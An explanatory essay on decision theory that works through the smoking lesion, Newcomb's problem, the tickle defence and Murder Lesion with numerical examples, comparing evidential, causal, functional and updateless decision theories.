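# Common causes that act through an agent's own reasoning or decision procedure

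## What does it mean for a common cause to act through an agent's reasoning?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will bring about. According to most theories, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. This difference matters when an act correlates with something the agent cares about without causing it. Such a correlation often comes from a common cause, an earlier fact that influences both.

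The best-known example is the smoking lesion. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts that in the 1950s tobacco companies responded to the evidence on lung cancer by suggesting that a genetic disposition produced both the desire to smoke and the disease. The thought experiment supposes that something like this is true and that the smoker knows it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits the problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Neal (2026), traces the pattern further back, to a 1969 example by Robert Nozick in which a gene gives people both a preference for an academic career and a horrible disease in middle age.

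In these versions, the gene or lesion affects what the agent likes. It could instead affect how the agent thinks, such as how heavily the agent weighs a distant risk or which decision theory the agent follows. These cases are harder, and working through the mild case with numbers makes it easier to see why.

### The ordinary smoking lesion

Suppose that 20% of a population have the lesion. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody without it does. The smoking rate is 80% among people with the lesion and 20% among people without it. Smoking has no effect on cancer. The agent deciding whether to smoke values smoking at +10 and cancer at −100.

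In a group of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion, and 160 of those smoke. Of the other 800, 160 also smoke. Half of the 320 smokers therefore have the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke) = 0.5. Only 40 of the 680 abstainers have it, so P(lesion | abstain) is about 0.059. The lesion accounts for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer. Once we know whether a person has the lesion, learning that they smoke doesn't change the probability that they get cancer. In technical terms, the lesion screens off cancer from smoking.

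Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an act by the expected utility on the condition that the agent performs it:

EDT: choose the act a that maximises E(U | A = a, x)

Here U is utility, A is the act, and x is what the agent has observed. Smoking scores 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40, and abstaining scores −0.059 × 100, or about −5.9. An EDT agent who takes these figures at face value abstains.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about:

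CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(U | do(A = a), x)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and distinguishes making the act a from learning that it is a. Making oneself smoke leaves the chance of the lesion at 0.2. Smoking therefore scores 10 − 20 = −10 and abstaining scores −20, so a CDT agent smokes. The gap of 10 does not depend on how common the lesion is, because smoking adds 10 whether or not a person has it.

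Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT and CDT in a common form. They divide the state of the world into factors that the act influences and factors K that it does not. The two formulas differ only in how they weight K. EDT uses Pr(K | A), the probability of K given the act, while CDT uses the unconditional probability Pr(K). In the example, K is the lesion, so EDT uses 0.5 for one act and 0.059 for the other, while CDT uses 0.2 for both.

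Few people think that the agent should abstain, and Neal knows of nobody who does. Defenders of EDT mostly agree, and deny that their theory recommends abstaining. They argue that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting up (the "tickle defence").

### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph shows the difference between the two calculations. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects:

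smoking ← lesion → cancer

Conditioning on smoking means keeping the 320 smokers and discarding everyone else. One can then infer backwards along the causal arrow, from smoking to the lesion, and forwards from the lesion to cancer, so an act can be evidence about something it does not affect.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an intervention as finding the node for the agent's action, cutting the links between it and its causes, setting it to the chosen value, and propagating the change through the remaining arrows. Intervening on smoking in this graph removes the arrow from lesion to smoking, so nothing connects smoking to cancer and the probability of the lesion doesn't change.

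Each operation matches a kind of study. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an EDT agent can get its probabilities by watching similar agents face the same choice. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts. In the population above, a survey would find cancer in 50% of smokers and 5.9% of abstainers, while a trial that assigned smoking at random would find it in about 20% of each group.

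Ordinary language has both operations too. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of Nazi Germany's attempt to build nuclear weapons. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, since he didn't use any. If Germany had had them, he would probably have used them. The indicative "if" adds a supposition to everything one already believes, which corresponds to conditioning. The subjunctive "if" changes one event and follows its consequences.

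The figures 0.5 and 0.059 are frequencies in a population, but the formulas call for the agent's own degrees of belief, and this mismatch causes trouble later. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists seldom distinguish the two, and gives each agent a separate variable for its subjective model of the world. In the example, the frequencies match the agent's degrees of belief only because the agent knows the survey and takes itself to be a typical member of the population. An agent that knows something unusual about itself, such as the theory it follows, may not be justified in using the population's figures.

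### Newcomb's problem

Many of the harder cases use the boxes from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. For an EDT agent, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't alter the contents and that two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the probability that the million is there, so it takes both. With these payoffs, the two theories conflict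 whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

For EDT and CDT, this problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares, following an observation by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, turn one into the other by renaming the variables. A predisposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion, taking both boxes becomes smoking, and the empty box becomes death. In both problems, a background fact that the act cannot affect determines whether the agent gets the large prize, and the agent then accepts or declines a small, certain gain. Someone who wants to take one box and also to smoke therefore needs a theory that treats a predictor differently from a lesion.

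### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) to draw that distinction. They regard an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed way of getting from beliefs and goals to an act. The agent chooses as if it were setting the output of that function wherever anything computes it:

FDT: choose the act a that maximises E(U | do(F(x) = a))

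F is the function that the agent's decision procedure computes. The formula still contains an intervention, as CDT's does, but on a logical fact instead of a bodily movement. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's stays the same.

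A good predictor contains a model of the agent, and so in effect computes F. When an FDT agent imagines F giving "two-box", it imagines the forecast changing as well, and arrives at the same $990,000 against $11,000 as an EDT agent. A lesion computes nothing. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for the smoking lesion, the agent's function has an arrow to the act and none to cancer. With the numbers above, the probability of the lesion stays at 0.2, the scores are −10 and −20, and the agent smokes. (Whether the missing arrow can stay missing when the lesion alters the function itself is a matter of dispute.)

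FDT's verdict in these cases depends on where the arrows go in the graph, and FDT has no settled method for placing them. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for dependence on logical facts, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues go further and hold that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. So when an author reports FDT's verdict on an unusual case, they have usually drawn the graph by intuition.

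Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also attends to the output of the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein identify that as one of its two leading ideas. The other is that the agent should choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make, before it takes account of what it has in fact observed:

UDT: choose the policy π that maximises E(U | do(Π = π)), then perform π(x)

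Π stands for the policy that the agent's algorithm computes. The expectation no longer includes the observation x, which the agent uses only at the end, to look up what the policy prescribes.

A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows what this changes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, will leave the $1,000 in the other. EDT and CDT agents who see the million treat its presence as given and take both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so they nearly always find the first box empty, and they average $11,000. An agent that sticks to a policy of taking only the first box if it is full, and both if it is empty, averages $990,010.

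Dai's proposal was informal, and the "do" in the formula above is one reading of it. MacDermott and colleagues describe UDT as evidential in intention, but they prefer to interpret it through logical interventions, partly because it seems to give a different answer in the smoking lesion than a plainly evidential version, updateless EDT. Updateless EDT drops the "do" and conditions on the policy: E(U | Π = π). Updateless CDT keeps the "do" but limits it to physical effects. In the ordinary smoking lesion, the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so choosing a policy is just choosing an act. If policies correlate with the lesion as strongly as acts do, updateless EDT scores smoking at −40 and abstaining at −5.9, as EDT does, because choosing early does not by itself remove the correlation.

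### Where the common cause can enter

So far, the arrow from lesion to smoking has stood for an unspecified influence. Sjölander's model lets us ask what that influence is. He expands the graph so that the act depends on the agent's decision theory and its subjective model of the world, as well as on the lesion. He notes that if an agent follows EDT or CDT exactly, the theory and the model together determine the act, so the lesion cannot also affect it directly. If the lesion still makes a difference, it must change something the calculation uses, change the calculation itself, or interfere with the result. Sjölander assumes for simplicity that the lesion doesn't affect the agent's theory or model, but his framework allows arrows from the lesion to both.

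In the mildest case, the common cause acts through a desire that the agent can feel. The lesion produces a craving, the craving raises the value of smoking, and the agent reasons about that value as it would about any other. The lesion affects the choice only through this craving, which the agent can notice before choosing.

The lesion may also change the agent's utility function without the agent being able to tell. Yudkowsky and Soares formalise the smoking lesion this way. In their version, the lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has. The two are identical except that one values smoking at −$1. The agent calculates with its function but cannot inspect it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells, a leading defender of EDT, that this is contrived, since people usually have some idea of what they want.

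Third, a common cause can affect how the agent weighs its reasons or breaks ties. Two people with the same beliefs, desires and decision theory can still choose differently because one of them gives more attention to immediate pleasure or tends to make a particular mistake. Neal allows for this when he observes that people with the same beliefs and desires may differ in how well they apply their rules. The smallest influence of this kind is one that only breaks ties. If cancer had a value of about −22.7 instead of −100 in the numerical example, both acts would score about −1.3 under EDT, and a lesion that only tipped evenly balanced decisions could determine the choice.

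The lesion might also determine which decision theory the agent runs. Neal distinguishes a "smoking lesion affecting desire" from a "smoking lesion affecting decision rule", and defends the coherence of the second against Arif Ahmed and Eells, who both dismissed it. Ahmed argued that a lesion which promotes smoking must promote it even among people who have never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT agree for these people, so the lesion must promote smoking in some way other than by changing their decision rule. Eells argued that a rational agent's beliefs and desires determine which act is correct, so a common cause cannot influence a rational person's choice of rule. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) points out that Eells's defence of EDT rests on the assumption that the cause works only through beliefs and desires.

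Neal answers Ahmed with a story in which everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking correlated with cancer without causing it. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some people smoked and others refrained. Later research established that a correlation existed, and a trial that forced randomly chosen people to smoke showed that it was not causal. Interviews found no difference between smokers and abstainers in what they believed or wanted. The remaining explanation is that some common cause affects both cancer and the rule by which people decide. Neal grants that this is rather implausible, though not much more so than the usual smoking lesion. He replies to Eells that the argument needs everyone involved to be perfectly rational and make no mistakes about decision theory, which is hard to believe given decades of dispute over Newcomb's problem. The reply seems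 right as far as it goes. Ahmed's point counts against a realistic lesion of this kind, but a thought experiment can stipulate that everybody knows the facts.

A lesion of this sort is harder to reason about because it acts on the agent's process of choosing. A lesion that changes tastes alters an input to the agent's calculation, and the agent can take that input as given and decide what to do about it. When the lesion acts on how the agent weighs its reasons or on its decision theory, the agent may still work out that P(lesion | smoke) is 0.5, but the lesion influences how it responds to that number. There is also no craving beforehand to indicate whether the agent has the lesion. In Neal's case, the agent gets that evidence by deciding.

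The agent also cannot check its reasoning by asking whether it seems sound. People with the lesion tend to use a rule that leads them to smoke, people without it tend to use one that leads them to abstain, and both groups think their own rule is rational. This makes it odd to advise someone to follow CDT. Such advice presupposes that the person is free to accept or reject it, but if the lesion largely determines who finds CDT convincing, then being convinced is already evidence of having the lesion.

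Finally, a common cause can act after the decision, by making the agent do something other than what it decided. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who must take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes and makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. An agent who learns that this has happened must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. The ray is a common cause of the unexpected act and the bill. The other cases let us treat the decision and the act as the same thing, but here we have to distinguish them, because the ray changes the act without affecting the reasoning. For an agent nearly certain to decide on $1, taking $100 would be evidence of a cosmic ray, but deciding to take $100 would not.

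## When does knowing one's own motives cancel the evidence, and when does it not?

The tickle defence is named after an imagined bodily signal. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes an agent in Newcomb's problem whose little finger tickles if and only if the million is in the box. Once the agent has noticed whether its finger tickles, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box.

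Real agents have no such finger. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), argues that a thoughtful agent has something just as good, namely knowledge of its own beliefs and desires (a "metatickle"). He thinks that the right choice in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes. Several philosophers who agree with him about that have given up EDT. Eells tries to show instead that EDT, correctly applied, recommends the same acts as CDT. His argument runs roughly as follows:

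1. A common cause influences a rational agent's act only by influencing its beliefs and desires, and the agent believes this.
2. The agent knows what its beliefs and desires are.
3. So, given what the agent already knows, its act is no further evidence about the common cause.

The first premise is stronger than it looks. In the passage Huttegger quotes, Eells assumes that the common cause gives a rational person beliefs and desires in light of which the telltale act is the best one. On this assumption, the lesion cannot make anyone reason badly or act in ways their reasons don't support.

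### The defence with numbers

In the ordinary smoking lesion case, 200 of 1,000 people have the lesion. As before, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, smoking is worth +10, and cancer is worth −100. If the lesion works by producing a craving, which 80% of carriers and 20% of other people have, then 160 carriers and 160 non-carriers have the craving, so P(lesion | craving) = 0.5.

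Suppose also that 60% of the people with the craving smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Then 96 of the 192 who smoke are carriers, and so are 64 of the 128 who abstain. For an agent who feels the craving, the probability of the lesion is 0.5 whether or not it smokes. EDT scores smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so the agent smokes.

EDT also scored smoking at −40 in the ordinary version, but its score for abstaining has changed from −5.9. That figure came from comparing the agent with abstainers in general, most of whom never had a craving. This agent has one whether or not it abstains.

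The bad news hasn't gone away. The agent's probability of having the lesion rose from 0.2 to 0.5 when it noticed the craving, and it stays there. The defence only needs the act to add nothing to that. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains this with the causal graph. The craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking:

smoking ← craving ← lesion → cancer

Conditioning on the craving therefore removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, just as conditioning on the gene would. Vassend sees this as an imitation of causal reasoning within EDT, since from a causal point of view the agent is holding a confounder fixed. An evidentialist can answer that the agent conditions on the craving because EDT requires it to condition on everything it knows, including that it has a craving, and not for causal reasons.

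### When the lesion also affects giving in

Now suppose the lesion affects whether people act on the craving. The craving is as common as before and feels the same to everyone, but 90% of carriers who have it give in, compared with 30% of non-carriers who have it.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with the craving | 144 | 16 |
| Others with the craving | 48 | 112 |
| Probability of the lesion, given craving and act | 0.75 | 0.125 |
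| EDT score | −65 | −12.5 |
| CDT score | −40 | −50 |

The EDT agent abstains and the CDT agent, who uses 0.5 for both acts, smokes, so the two theories disagree again even though the agent knows exactly what it wants. Examining the craving more closely wouldn't help, because carriers and non-carriers feel the same thing. They differ in what they do about it, and the agent finds out which group it resembles by acting. The graph now has a second path from lesion to smoking that bypasses the craving, and conditioning on the craving leaves that path open. The tickle defence therefore fails when the cause acts on the decision procedure in this way.

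Even a small effect of the lesion on the choice to smoke can lead EDT to recommend abstaining. Smoking is worth a tenth as much as avoiding cancer, so EDT recommends it only if smoking raises the probability of the lesion by less than 0.1 compared with abstaining. If 65% of carriers and 55% of others gave in to the craving, the probability of the lesion would be 0.542 given smoking and 0.4375 given abstaining, so EDT would recommend abstaining. The threshold is much lower in Newcomb's problem, where EDT recommends two-boxing only if the corresponding gap is below 0.001.

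*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* claims that causal and evidential theories, "properly qualified", agree on examples with common causes. This is true here only if the qualifications exclude lesions that affect whether people give in.

### Agents who don't know themselves

The numbers in the table also fit another explanation. Perhaps the lesion works only through desire, and carriers give in more often because their cravings are stronger, but the agent can tell only that it has a craving, not how strong it is. In that case the first premise is true and the second is false, and this agent could in principle solve its problem by paying closer attention to what it feels.

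In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis (1981) granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also be able to identify what is rational for a partly rational agent. Such an agent may respond to something besides its beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong they are before it acts.

Huttegger replies that CDT idealises too, since it needs the agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be beyond a less than ideal agent. Huttegger also argues that Lewis changes the subject, because deciding which theory is the better guide requires comparing the best version of each, and whether a given agent can follow the guidance is a separate question. A third reply is that an agent can't calculate expected utilities without access to the probabilities and utilities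 that go into them. Huttegger borrows a related point from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who finds it unclear how anyone could act on beliefs without introspective access to them. This access needn't be conscious, because if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs.

These replies have some force against the self-ignorance half of Lewis's objection, since an agent that really computes −40 and −50 must have put in a value for smoking. They are much weaker against the other half, because an agent could know every number in its calculation and still be more likely to smoke if it has the lesion.

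In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) worries that the defence may show only that EDT gives right answers to strongly rational agents, and he quotes Eells himself as saying that a decision theory should preferably apply to less sophisticated ones. The debates about a felt tickle and about self-knowledge soon merged. Jackson and Pargetter (1983) criticised the tickle defence in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong*. A 1985 collection reprinted their paper with a postscript by Jackson on the metatickle version, and Eells replied in the same volume.

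### Slips between choice and act

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that Eells needs a third premise. The first two remove the link between the common cause and the agent's choice, but EDT evaluates acts, and even an agent with complete self-knowledge can fail to do what it has chosen. Eells therefore has to assume that such slips in one direction are no more closely tied to the common cause than slips in the other.

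Armendt's counterexample is a version of the prisoner's dilemma by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners who think very alike must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they get four years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In van Fraassen's version, each prisoner might also fail to carry out their choice, and if one fails, the other probably does too.

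Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess and infers that the other prisoner has too. If the prisoner confesses, both can expect four years. If the prisoner stays silent, that would mean they had slipped and failed to carry out their decision. The other would then probably have slipped in the same way, and both would get one year. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore favours staying silent. Knowing one's beliefs and desires doesn't cancel this evidence, because slips don't depend on them.

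Eells and Elliott Sober reply, in a passage Armendt quotes, that an agent who believes its problem calls for rational decision should regard the direction of any slip as random. If the agent believes that something will force its act to fit the correlation however it deliberates, deliberating has little point. They add that when EDT does worse than CDT here, it does so to the extent that the problem is unsuitable for decision theory. Armendt answers that slips can correlate with the outcome without making deliberation pointless. Even if suitability comes in degrees, EDT still goes wrong in problems that are suitable to a considerable degree.

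Armendt seems right about that, though realistic examples are hard to think of. Sobel can't see how anything could stop both prisoners at once from carrying out their decisions except by changing their minds. An evidentialist could also apply EDT to decisions instead of completed acts. On Eells's first two premises, deciding to confess gives no further information about the other prisoner's decision, so it comes out better if slips are rare. This approach doesn't help in the table above if the lesion makes people *decide* to smoke.

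### Problems where neither act is always better

Smoking and two-boxing are each better than the alternative whatever the hidden fact is. So if self-knowledge removes the correlation, it doesn't matter what probability the agent then gives to the hidden fact. Sobel shows that in some other cases this probability does matter.

In his Popcorn Problem, someone in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, the screen flashes the word "popcorn" too briefly for anyone to notice consciously. The person is very suggestible, so they are nearly sure that they will go for popcorn if and only if the signal has affected them. Going is very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. Staying put is bad if there is popcorn and so-so otherwise.

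Sobel doesn't give numbers, so suppose that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. Let the probability of popcorn be 0.01 overall, 0.9 if the person goes and about 0.001 if not. Under CDT, going is worth −9.8 and staying −0.05. Under EDT, going is worth 8 and staying just under 0. An EDT agent sees that going looks better, expects to go, and becomes confident that there is popcorn. Suppose that by the end of its deliberation the correlation has vanished, as Eells says it should, and the probability of popcorn is 0.9 for either act. Going is then worth 8 and staying −4.5, so the agent goes even though the popcorn has almost certainly sold out.

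An evidentialist can object that an agent who knows its inclination to go came from an EDT calculation has no reason to attribute that inclination to a hidden signal. If the agent would have gone without the signal, going is not evidence of popcorn, and with the probability of popcorn at 0.01, EDT recommends staying. But if the agent now intends to stay, only the signal is likely to make it go, so going becomes evidence of popcorn again. The objection also requires more self-knowledge than Eells did, since the agent must know what is producing its inclination as well as what it wants.

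Sobel notes that the same probabilities could also arise if the manager were a very reliable predictor who stocks popcorn for those who will come to buy it. Knowing why it is inclined to go would then not help the agent, because the manager would have foreseen that reasoning too. But an agent who goes will usually find popcorn. Whether going is still a mistake depends on one's view of one-boxing, so this version is unlikely to persuade a committed evidentialist.

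Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, also asks what the two kinds of agent would hope for. In the lesion population, hearing that a friend smokes raises the probability that the friend has the lesion from 0.2 to 0.5. On EDT's measure of value, one should hope that the friend abstains, while on CDT's one should hope that the friend smokes, because the friend enjoys it and it does no harm. Knowing one's own cravings doesn't cancel this evidence about the friend. Sobel thinks the disagreement matters if a good theory of choice should fit smoothly with a good theory of what to want to be true. An evidentialist can doubt that the two should fit, or accept that the news about the friend is bad.

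### Ahmed's defence of the first premise

Arif Ahmed names the two premises in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). "Mental causation" is the premise that the undesirable event influences the choice only through the agent's present desires and beliefs. "Transparency" is the premise that the agent knows enough about those desires and beliefs that its choice provides no further evidence about the event.

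He argues that a lesion would most plausibly work through mental causation, because we already know of bodily states that affect what people want. For example, smoking is thought to strengthen the desire to smoke by activating the brain's reward pathway, and other addictive drugs may do something similar. He also cites his argument about people who have never heard of the correlation.

Addiction is a slightly awkward example because many smokers want to quit and fail, which could mean that addiction affects the step from desire to action. Alternatively, their desire to smoke may have been stronger all along. An agent who isn't sure which description fits can't be sure of the premise.

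Ahmed doesn't require certainty, and for several of his cases he calculates how confident the agent has to be. We can do the same here. Suppose the agent gives probability *q* to the hypothesis that the lesion also affects giving in, with the 90% and 30% rates above, and thinks that if the hypothesis is false, 60% of both groups give in. Smoking then raises the probability of the lesion by 0.625*q* compared with abstaining. EDT recommends smoking if this difference is below 0.1, so *q* must be below 0.16. An agent who is 90% sure that the lesion works only through desire will smoke, and one who is 80% sure will not.

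Ahmed doesn't apply the premise everywhere. In discussing the prisoner's dilemma, he allows that two players may resemble each other in how they reason or carry out decisions, as well as in what they want. The tickle defence then fails, and he is happy with that result because he thinks EDT is right to recommend cooperating. So mental causation is a claim about realistic medical cases, and it leaves open what an agent should do if a common cause does affect its reasoning. Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld (2018) build this limit into their own version of the argument. They say that a cause might modify an agent's beliefs, desires or decision algorithm, and claim only that an EDT agent knows enough about the first two.

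### Could an agent know its own procedure too?

If knowing one's desires cancels the evidence from a cause that works through desires, knowing one's decision procedure might do the same for a cause that works through the procedure, and in some cases it does. Suppose the lesion affects whether the 320 people with the craving are impulsive or steady. Of the 160 carriers, 150 are impulsive, compared with 30 of the 160 others. Impulsive people give in 95% of the time and steady people 15% of the time, whether or not they have the lesion. The overall rates are the same as before, 90% among carriers and 30% among the others.

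An agent who knows that it is impulsive has a probability of 150/180, or about 0.83, of having the lesion, whether or not it smokes. Under EDT, smoking scores about −73 and abstaining about −83. For an agent who knows that it is steady, the probability is 10/140, or about 0.07, and the scores are about 3 and −7. Smoking scores higher for both, so the defence works again one level up, where the agent knows whether it is impulsive or steady.

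An agent may be able to learn its motives before acting, from a record of its past choices. On these figures, someone who has given in to five cravings in a row can be more than 99.9% sure of being impulsive, and resisting the sixth would hardly change that. The record is useful only if it reflects the same tendency as the present choice. If the lesion affects how people respond to arguments about lesions, years of unreflective smoking may provide very little evidence about whether someone has it.

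The trait also has to account for the whole of the lesion's remaining influence. If impulsive carriers gave in more often than impulsive non-carriers, the act would be evidence again, and the agent would need to know about that difference too. On the other hand, the agent can know too much. If it knew its procedure completely, along with everything that goes into it, it could work out what it was going to do. The other act would then have probability zero, and the conditional probability that EDT needs for it would be undefined. (Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own acts at all.)

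The agent may also know that it follows EDT exactly. Exact followers of EDT with the same beliefs and desires all do the same thing, apart from ties, so among them the act can't indicate who has the lesion. The 90% and 30% must describe people who decide in some other way. It seems that the agent can ignore those figures, assign the lesion a probability of 0.5 whichever act it chooses, and smoke.

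This result is fragile. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows EDT exactly and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is an ordinary person with the rates in the table. If exact followers smoke, then only ordinary people abstain, so the probability of the lesion is 0.125 given abstaining and still about 0.5 given smoking. EDT therefore scores abstaining at −12.5 and smoking at about −40, and recommends abstaining. If exact followers abstain, then only ordinary people smoke. Smoking scores −65 and abstaining about −50, so EDT again recommends abstaining. Lowering the 1% doesn't help, because only ordinary people perform the act that exact followers avoid, so the probability of the lesion given that act depends on them alone.

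The defence works only if the agent believes that any departures from EDT would be unrelated, or nearly unrelated, to the lesion. This belief resembles the third premise Armendt identified, but it covers failures of reasoning as well as failures to carry out a choice. People can reasonably believe this about themselves in ordinary life, but it is hard to believe in a case that stipulates a lesion affecting how people reason.

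Huttegger says that an agent acts "with integrity" if its choice depends only on its probabilities, its utilities and a decision rule that it regards as correct. An agent lacks this integrity if it fully knows its own attitudes and its act is still evidence about the hidden fact, because it must then believe that something else influences what it does. Huttegger finds nothing irrational in this belief at first sight, but thinks that it leaves the agent "of two minds", partly deliberating and partly observing itself. A CDT agent in the same position can still use its unconditional probabilities and smoke, but it too must admit that something besides its reasons helped determine the act. Huttegger thinks it may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

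Acting with integrity in this sense doesn't rule out every cause that works through the procedure. Someone whose lesion had made CDT seem obviously right could follow it exactly and act with complete integrity.

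## What does the smoking-lesion steelman show about evidential decision theory?

In the ordinary smoking lesion, 80% of people with the lesion smoke, and so do 20% of people without it. If everyone followed EDT exactly and had the same tastes, they would all use these rates to reach the same verdict and abstain, which would make the rates false. The lesion couldn't make its carriers smoke either, because a carrier who smoked would no longer be following EDT.

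In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. A population of exact EDT followers can settle into a stable pattern, but it differs from the one in the story. If people depart from EDT's advice only by accident, and the lesion doesn't affect accidents, the probability of the lesion is 0.2 whichever act a person performs. EDT then gives the same scores as CDT, so everyone smokes except by accident and the example no longer counts against EDT.

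A reply in *tobytrem's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, extends the complaint to CDT. If everyone follows CDT exactly, everyone smokes, so the smoking rate can't differ between carriers and others. If the agent is unusual in following CDT, it shouldn't apply the population's figures to itself. The reply concludes that the problem can test a decision theory only if the agent is misinformed or a lesion interferes with its reasoning. According to *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, another online discussion, the question is ill defined if a lesion interferes with the agent's reasoning, because the agent may be unable to carry out some strategies, or may manage them only with some probability.

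An EDT agent still can't ignore all data about people who reason differently. If everyone who had ever jumped off a cliff had been drunk, a sober EDT agent should still expect to get hurt if it jumped, because the fall causes the injury regardless of why someone jumps. The lesion's correlation with smoking, by contrast, arises entirely from the way people decide. A well-posed version of the problem has to specify where that correlation comes from in a population that includes the agent.

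### Murder Lesion

A similar gap appears in Murder Lesion, a problem that *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* credits to the philosopher Andy Egan. Someone is aiming a gun at a despot and cares only about whether shooting will improve life for their fellow citizens. Killing the despot is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because it angers him, and not shooting is worth 0. In the population, 20% have a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

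In a group of 1,000, 160 carriers and 80 others shoot, so two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion. EDT scores shooting at about −16.7 and recommends not shooting. CDT starts from the unconditional probability of 0.2, which gives shooting a score of 2. But as the agent becomes more confident that it will shoot, it also becomes more confident that it has the lesion, and shooting starts to look bad.

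In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) follow the philosopher James Joyce in supposing that the agent stops deliberating when the two acts look equally good, which happens when the probability of the lesion is 0.25. They conclude that a CDT agent will shoot with a probability of 25%, however strong the correlation. But with the rates above, the probability of shooting is about 32%. If the correlation is perfect, it is 25%, and then every shot misses and the agent averages −7.5. Levinstein and Soares consider this irrational because an agent that never shoots gets 0.

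Levinstein and Soares's own theory, FDT, doesn't give an immediate answer to Murder Lesion. The obvious graph would have an arrow from the lesion to FDT's output. But FDT is a deterministic function, so given an agent's probabilities, utilities and causal graph, its output can't depend on whether the agent has the lesion. If the lesion affects who shoots, then something besides FDT's output must help determine the act. Levinstein and Soares conclude that the case is "underspecified" for FDT. Demski cites their work as showing that Murder Lesion is ill-posed, but the conference version available when he wrote, Soares and Levinstein (2017), also calls it "underspecified". That is a weaker claim, because a missing detail is easier to fix than a contradiction, and they suggest one way to fill it in.

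In their version, each person has either "shoot" or "abstain" wiring. A carrier has the shoot wiring with probability *x*, and a non-carrier has the abstain wiring with probability *x*. With probability *y*, the wiring determines whether the person shoots, regardless of what FDT recommends. Otherwise, the person does as FDT recommends. The recommendation therefore matters only in 1 − *y* of cases, and 20% of those involve carriers. Shooting in these cases has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so recommending it adds 2 − 2*y* overall, and FDT recommends shooting.

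This answer depends on FDT having control equally often in both groups. If FDT had control over a third more often among carriers than among non-carriers, it would recommend not shooting. Levinstein and Soares accept that different specifications can have different correct answers. They also grant that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors that FDT doesn't control.

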